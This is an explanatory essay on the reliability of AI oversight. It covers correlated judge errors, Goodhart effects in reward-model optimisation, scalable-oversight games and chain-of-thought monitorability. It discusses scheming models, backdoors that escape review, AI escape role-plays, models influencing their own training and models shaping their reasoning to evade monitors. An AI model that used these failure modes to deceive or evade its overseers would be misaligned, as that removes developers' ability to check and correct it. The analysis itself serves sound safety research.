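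More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges built from five small open models and found that together they were worth 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from the same developer.

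The effective number of judges measures lost information but doesn't predict accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three leading models from different developers had reached 93.3% alone.

A panel of models can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

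### When many findings share one assumption

Shared errors also affect the evidence behind a safety decision. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. The company starts from even odds and has ten research papers on the question, all written by AI agents. Each paper's method always clears a safe model and clears a scheming one a third of the time. If the methods' errors are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

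Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten methods depend on the same false assumption and would therefore pass any model. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers of the same kind would not lower it. Papers may share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, or because the human reviewers have the same biases. A developer who treats the papers as independent will be badly overconfident, even if nobody tried to mislead anyone.

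Such dependence can appear suddenly. If a new model becomes able to influence its own training, the argument of every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once. A gradual rise in capability can then remove most of the evidence for safety in one step.

### Sharp-threshold theorems

Many rules besides majority voting produce a threshold. Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai proved in 1996 that if a rule combines n independent inputs, treats them all alike, and never gives a worse outcome when an input improves, its transition window shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log n.

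A judge is pivotal if changing that judge's vote would change the verdict. The slope of the curve equals the average number of pivotal judges, so a small rise in p raises the panel's accuracy by that many times as much. With 101 judges, each is pivotal when the other 100 split evenly, which happens 8% of the time at p = 50%. The average number of pivotal judges there is therefore 8, and one more percentage point of individual accuracy adds eight points to the panel's. The slope at p = 50% rises to 25 with 1,001 judges and 80 with 10,001. If the panel always follows one particular judge, the slope is 1 at every panel size.

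Random satisfiability has a sharp threshold of the same kind. Suppose a 3-SAT formula has n variables and m random clauses. Each clause rules out one eighth of all settings of the variables, so the average number of satisfying settings is 2ⁿ(7/8)^m. At 5.5 clauses per variable, this average is about 0.016 for 100 variables and 10⁻¹⁸ for 1,000, so a large formula almost certainly has no solution.

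The actual threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. Physicists calculate that it is about 4.27 clauses per variable. As the ratio rises past this threshold, large formulas go from nearly all having a solution to nearly none having one. Friedgut proved in 1999 that the range of ratios over which this change happens shrinks as the number of variables grows.

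These theorems suggest testing any claim that oversight will fail suddenly by checking whether the transition window shrinks as the system grows. A steep curve measured at a single size can't show whether it does.

### A "phase transition" in human skill

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports a "sharp phase transition" in a simulation of people who delegate work to AI. If the simulation is right, human reviewers could lose their skill abruptly as AI improves. Each simulated person gains skill through practice, loses it through disuse, and delegates more when the AI is better than they are or when others delegate. The AI's capability, K, and the person's skill both run from 0 to 1.

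| AI capability | Average human skill at the end of the run |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The steepest slope, near K = 0.85, is 12.0, so raising K by 0.01 there lowers average skill by about 0.12. This slope lies between those for 101 and 1,001 voting judges. The stated methods use only one population size, 100 people, so the results don't show whether the window shrinks as the population grows. Running the model with 1,000 and 10,000 people would help answer this. If the slope stayed near 12, the decline would be rapid but smooth.

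The threshold's position is also uncertain. Without randomness, the equations have a stable state for every K below 1 in which people keep all their skill. In the simulation, random fluctuations push people out of that state at values of K below 1. Running the simulation for more than 200 steps might give more people time to fall into dependence, which would move the threshold.

The evidence that people lose skills is better than the evidence for a threshold. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on unassisted exams, and another in which endoscopists detected 21% fewer growths after 12 weeks of AI assistance. They fitted their model's forgetting rates to such data, but describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

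### Selecting on a score with normal errors

Training an AI system on an evaluator's scores selects for whatever the evaluator rates highly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim for it. How much less reliable it becomes depends on the errors in the measure.

Suppose a score U is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among candidates with score u, the probability of a true value v is proportional to

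exp(−v²/2σ_V²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2σ_X²),

where σ_V² and σ_X² are the variances of V and X. As a function of v, this is another normal curve, centred on u·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). The average true value is therefore a fixed share of the score. If V and X have equal variances, half of every extra point is real and half is error. The score overstates the value by more and more, but choosing a higher score always raises the expected value.

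### Selecting on a score with heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V still has a standard normal distribution, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. A candidate with true value v needs an error of at least t − v to reach a score of t. At t = 10, a candidate with true value 1 is only 1.37 times as likely to pass as one with true value 0. At t = 100, the ratio is 1.03. With normal errors of variance 1, the ratio at t = 10 would be about 15,000.

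With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio (t/(t − v))³ approaches 1 for any fixed v as t rises, so passing the test gives less and less information about v. When V is normal, values of v close to t are far rarer than errors of that size, so too few candidates pass because of their true value for selection to work. The average true value of those who pass therefore returns to zero, the average for all candidates.

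| Candidates kept | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works about equally well with either kind of error, so a developer who only ever kept the top 10% would have no warning of what stronger selection would do.

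*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results for much wider families of distributions. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the gain tends to zero as selection strengthens. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the gain grows without limit. An earlier blog post, *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023), considers tails that fall roughly as e^(−x^c) and puts the switch between the two results at c = 1. The switch is sharp only in the limit, and at any fixed strength of selection, moving c from 1.01 to 0.99 changes the result only slightly.

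Developers often limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's outputs from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this limit doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. In the 1/x³ example, the probability of an output with an error above a million is 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score, but only about 0.0003 to the divergence. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 5.9.

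They also looked at the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

### When error depends on value

Critics most often attack the assumption of independence. One reviewer of *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?* pointed out that an expert usually judges a research proposal well, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Such an error isn't random noise added to the proposal's quality.

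Even light-tailed errors can then limit the gain from selection. In a counterexample from the discussion, the true value V is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors. The average true value of these high scorers approaches 1, not 0 as suggested in the discussion, because candidates at the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, the gain stops growing as selection gets stronger. If the error had variance 4 for every candidate, the gain would have no limit, so a more accurate evaluator can give worse results under strong selection.

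*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the case where V and X are jointly normal and dependent. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps this ratio positive. Without that assumption, selecting for a higher score can lower the expected true value. For example, when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers it by a quarter of a point.

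In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is small. Strong selection then drives the true value from its average of 1 down to its minimum of 0. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is harmful rather than merely useless, as in the weak form.

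Some readers also objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result that leaves developers no worse off than before they began selecting. The authors replied that they meant it in the sense of "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses a skill completely, and that the original model may itself be dangerous if it is highly capable. They also pointed to Cassidy Laidlaw's 2025 result that limiting the chi-squared divergence keeps the gap between score and true value bounded if the two are correlated under the original model. Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL does, so limiting it also prevents training from making good but rare outputs common. The limit is therefore mainly useful if the original model is already capable.

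### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what selection does in practice. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard of true value and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

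- d(α − βd) when the smaller reward model picked the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

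If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise roughly in a straight line as d increases. The measured curves bend and eventually fall, so some errors must violate that assumption. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

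The decline past the peak is gradual. On the best-of-n curve, going 20% past the best value of d loses only 4% of the peak gain, and the whole gain disappears at twice the best value. If the peak came at the best of 1,000 answers, a developer would have to choose from about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. The more capable model did not overoptimise sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

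Performance did show something like a threshold in the amount of data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, while all of them improved steadily with more. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K here is the limit on KL divergence. This gives a bend where K equals log M, but no jump. Beyond the bend, only more data can raise the ceiling on the gain, and only very slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Their experiments fit the formula well, although log M without the square root fits almost as well.

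An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to where a model's performance will peak when it is trained against that evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing and used them to train AI writers. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories, but those that answered directly produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had no special training. The ratings come from another AI judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, so they may not match human opinion.

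No model in these experiments tried to deceive its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so, and warned that the smooth curves might break down once models could, perhaps with abrupt changes in behaviour. Irving's expectation of a phase shift concerns the same possibility.

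## Measurements of AI oversight

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers train against an imperfect score. Others have measured oversight more directly, by testing AI overseers against models that try to get past them. In early 2025, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* set 14 language models against one another in four games, and nearly every model played both roles in every game.

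### Four games

The study measures a model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. To measure skill at a game, the researchers gave each model a separate Elo score for each role, fitted to the win rates between all pairs of models. If the opponent's game score is g points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)). That is 50% when the scores are equal, 24% when the opponent leads by 200 points and 9% when it leads by 400.

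| Game | The overseer's task | Whose game score rises with general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue for three rounds | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one hidden opponent | Both, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a back door | Both, the opponent's faster | 10.0% |
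| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Mostly the overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate's top ranking is misleading because the four games have different chance baselines. A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games.

These success rates come from extending fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. The rates also depend on the assumptions that the chain of overseers is the best possible and that the scores do not flatten. The models are old by now, since the strongest was a version of GPT-4o.

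A rising score can also reflect skills other than avoiding oversight. In Backdoor Code, the altered program had to pass its original tests, give a wrong output on an input that the opponent chose, and escape detection by the overseer. More capable models met the first two conditions more often, but their working back doors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. The opponent's curve is therefore steep because more capable models are better at programming.

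### What the fitted curves leave open

The researchers report the full predicted curve, which is flat, then rises, then flattens again, for a toy game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16, so more ability doesn't help a model that has found this strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers chose between a straight line and lines with a flat part at one or both ends.

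Neither these shapes nor the Elo formula contains a jump. Under the formula, the gap between the two players' game scores must always change by 1,023 points for the overseer's success rate to fall from 95% to 5%. If the overseer stays the same and each point of general ability adds one point to the opponent's game score, that fall spans 1,023 points of general ability, or about 102 if each point adds ten. A sudden failure among the tested models would therefore show up as a steep slope or a poor fit.

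The study could not have detected a failure outside its tested range. Suppose an overseer remains competitive until a model is 350 points more capable, and then the model discovers a blind spot and wins every time. No two models in the study were that far apart, so the data would look the same as if the decline were smooth. The fit is evidence for gradual degradation over a range of 274 points, but extending it beyond that range is an assumption.

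### Chains of overseers

The same study examines whether a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. The gap at each step is smaller than if the trusted model oversaw the strongest one directly, but every step must succeed.

The best number of steps depends on whether the overseer or its opponent has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose the final model is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, and game scores rise point for point with general ability. If an overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 600 points, the formula gives a success rate of 9% for one step, 41% for two, 62% for six and 44% for twenty. If the opponent leads by 100 points, the success rate is 0.2% for one step and 0.1% for two.

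The researchers prove that one step is still best when neither side has an advantage at equal ability. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps changes by whole numbers, but the success rate doesn't jump because the old and new plans do equally well at each switch. A developer could therefore see a sharp division in what to do even though the chance of success varies smoothly.

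For Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the calculated best number of steps keeps growing with the capability gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps. These numbers are calculated from single games, and nobody ran the multi-step chains. The calculations assume that each successfully overseen model becomes a trustworthy overseer and that the steps are independent. A model that merely appeared safe at one step would break both assumptions.

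### Nine monitors and one missing instruction

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether general ability determines how well a model oversees, using nine models from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If it does, better models should be better monitors on any task.

In Xu's setting, an assistant serves several customers and tells one of them a stored detail, such as a delivery address. A monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the assistant has leaked another customer's detail. If the two customers' addresses look equally plausible, nobody can tell from the exchange alone. Detecting the leak would require a second run with the other customer's data changed, to see whether the answer changes too.

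Xu measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean exchanges that it approves. No monitor that sees a single exchange can have a balanced accuracy above 1/2 + TV/2. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between a leak's and a clean exchange's probability of producing a record in any given set. TV is 0 if leaks look exactly like clean exchanges and 1 if they never look alike.

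Xu raised this distance by mixing in obvious leaks, such as a blood type in place of an address. When half the leaks are obvious, the distance is 0.5, and a monitor can reach 75% accuracy by blocking only the obvious ones. The attainable accuracy so rises linearly with the distance, from 50% to 100%, and the impossibility result applies only to the lower end of that range.

At the lower end, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At the upper end, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%, a shortfall of 39.1 points. The rank correlation between this shortfall and general capability was 0.15. With nine models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

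Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Average accuracy across the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Accuracy stayed at chance when leaks and clean exchanges looked the same, as the theorem requires. The remaining 16.2 points of error could reflect a lack of capability.

Other tests returned to leaks that one exchange can't reveal, and varied the evidence and the procedure separately.

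| Evidence for the monitor | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4%, using an imagined second run |
| A real second run with different data for the other customer | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The monitors needed both the evidence and the rule. Imagining the second run did not help them, because they guessed its result correctly only 1.2% of the time.

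This is a serious problem for measuring oversight against a single scale of capability. If we treat Xu's percentages as win rates, the added sentence had an effect equivalent to about 220 Elo points, nearly the full range of general ability among the 14 models in the other study. A curve that plots oversight against the capability gap holds only for one kind of evidence and one set of instructions. Changing either can move the curve, and may cost a developer much less than training a better monitor.

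However, the gains from a rule don't reliably carry over to other behaviors. Xu repeated the test with sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with whatever the user believes. With a second run and a rule, individual monitors scored from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it. A rule can also cause monitors to miss leaks. When monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges, because harmless wording varies between runs.

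Xu's first version also shows how easily such measurements can go wrong. Two leading models had approved all 40 of its test scenarios, but in 25 of 28 comparable cases the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this flaw overturned three findings.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight gap" in another sense, to mean the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can widen even if no monitor gets worse. In the earlier illustration, if agents submit twice as many changes and the staff stays the same, each change gets one hour instead of two, and the miss rate rises from 82% to 90%. The paper recommends that companies track errors that escaped review and how researchers spend their time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding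 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes similar figures that the company has started to publish.

### Evidence in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more to work with than their actions alone. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour from this text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises its 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments and are of three kinds:

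- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that this affected the answer.
- In process evaluations, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems it used.
- In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

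The main score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor detects by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, it rose in the early steps and then changed little. To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, possibly because a larger network can do more of the work without writing it down. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and loses a little capability, a tradeoff that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

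All these changes were gradual, but two training runs are a small sample, and OpenAI trained each model in the size comparison only once. The results also varied by subject, with monitors doing well on most evaluations and very badly on one about sycophancy.

The monitor also improved with more computing time, and improved faster when it could read the reasoning. Like Xu's results, this suggests that extra ability helps overseers more when they have better evidence.

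A later model, GPT-6 Astra, broke the reassuring pattern. Its safety card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI had warned that much larger training runs might have this effect. A drop between one model and the next doesn't establish a threshold, because developers usually change many things between releases. To find out whether the decline was sudden, OpenAI would have to run the same evaluations on intermediate versions of the model.

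Other researchers can now make such comparisons, because OpenAI has released many of the evaluations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare the model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, and finds the two about equal on process tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the score during reinforcement learning in two models, while *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability a training target. If training can raise the score, model size alone doesn't determine it. But by Goodhart's law, the score may then become a less reliable measure of monitorability when it is used as a target.

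One worry is that models will learn to control what they write. In tests of 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between this ability and monitorability depended on the evaluation and on what the model had to control. A single monitorability score may therefore leave out as much detail as a single capability score does.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the chain of thought itself on whether a person could follow it and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well. Emmons and colleagues warn that these scores describe models' default behaviour and can't replace tests with models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

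### When scoring makes gradual change look sudden

Many of these evaluations count each case as a success or a failure. Suppose a reviewer has to trace 20 links through a program and gets credit only if all 20 are right. As accuracy on each link improves from 80% to 90% and then 99%, the success rate goes from 1% to 12% to 82%. A chart of success rates would make steady progress on individual links look like a sudden new ability.

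Researchers have argued over this effect since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in language models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, small models scored close to zero or chance, and models above a certain size scored much higher. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases in one large collection of tasks used either exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, or a multiple-choice score that counts only the top choice. When the researchers gave partial credit to the same models' arithmetic answers, the improvement was smooth. Small test sets added to the problem, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing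 all 50 questions on a test and appearing to have no ability.

That explains many jumps, but not all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size. On several tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even when the researchers used continuous scores. This suggests that the curve bends, but not that it has a sharp threshold in the mathematical sense.

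Partial credit can also be misleading. A reviewer who traces 19 of 20 links correctly may still approve a back door, so a developer cares about the pass rate. The partial score is useful because it starts to change before the pass rate does. In Backdoor Code, for instance, researchers could track how often models produce working back doors separately from how often those back doors escape detection.

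Averages can have the opposite effect and hide sudden changes. When Xu lengthened the records that monitors had to read, average accuracy declined smoothly, but none of the seven models followed that curve. Only two got worse, by up to 39 points, and the rest stayed level or improved.

### Limits on a scale of capability

AI companies are now considering rules that depend on such scales. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way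 of saying that there are no limits.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, where its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. The scale is continuous, but solving an open problem is a pass/fail milestone.

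Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI reached a stated milestone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI policy writer Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

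Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of general capability.

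| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to let the loss fall below 0.89, they could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable, not the values.

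Altman and Brockman's proposal requires a common scale for people and AI systems. Perplexity is an awkward choice because AI passed human ability by that measure years ago. In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, even small language models predicted the next token better than people did. Kaplan's objection rests on the weaker assumption that capability has several dimensions. Capability can still be a matter of degree, but a limit on one dimension leaves developers free to advance along the others. Anthropic therefore wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research.

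The monitoring milestone has the same problem as the capability limit. If companies required an average score of 0.8 on OpenAI's 13 monitorability evaluations, a model could meet the requirement by scoring 0.87 on twelve of them and zero on the thirteenth, which might be the one that measures whether a monitor can detect sabotage.
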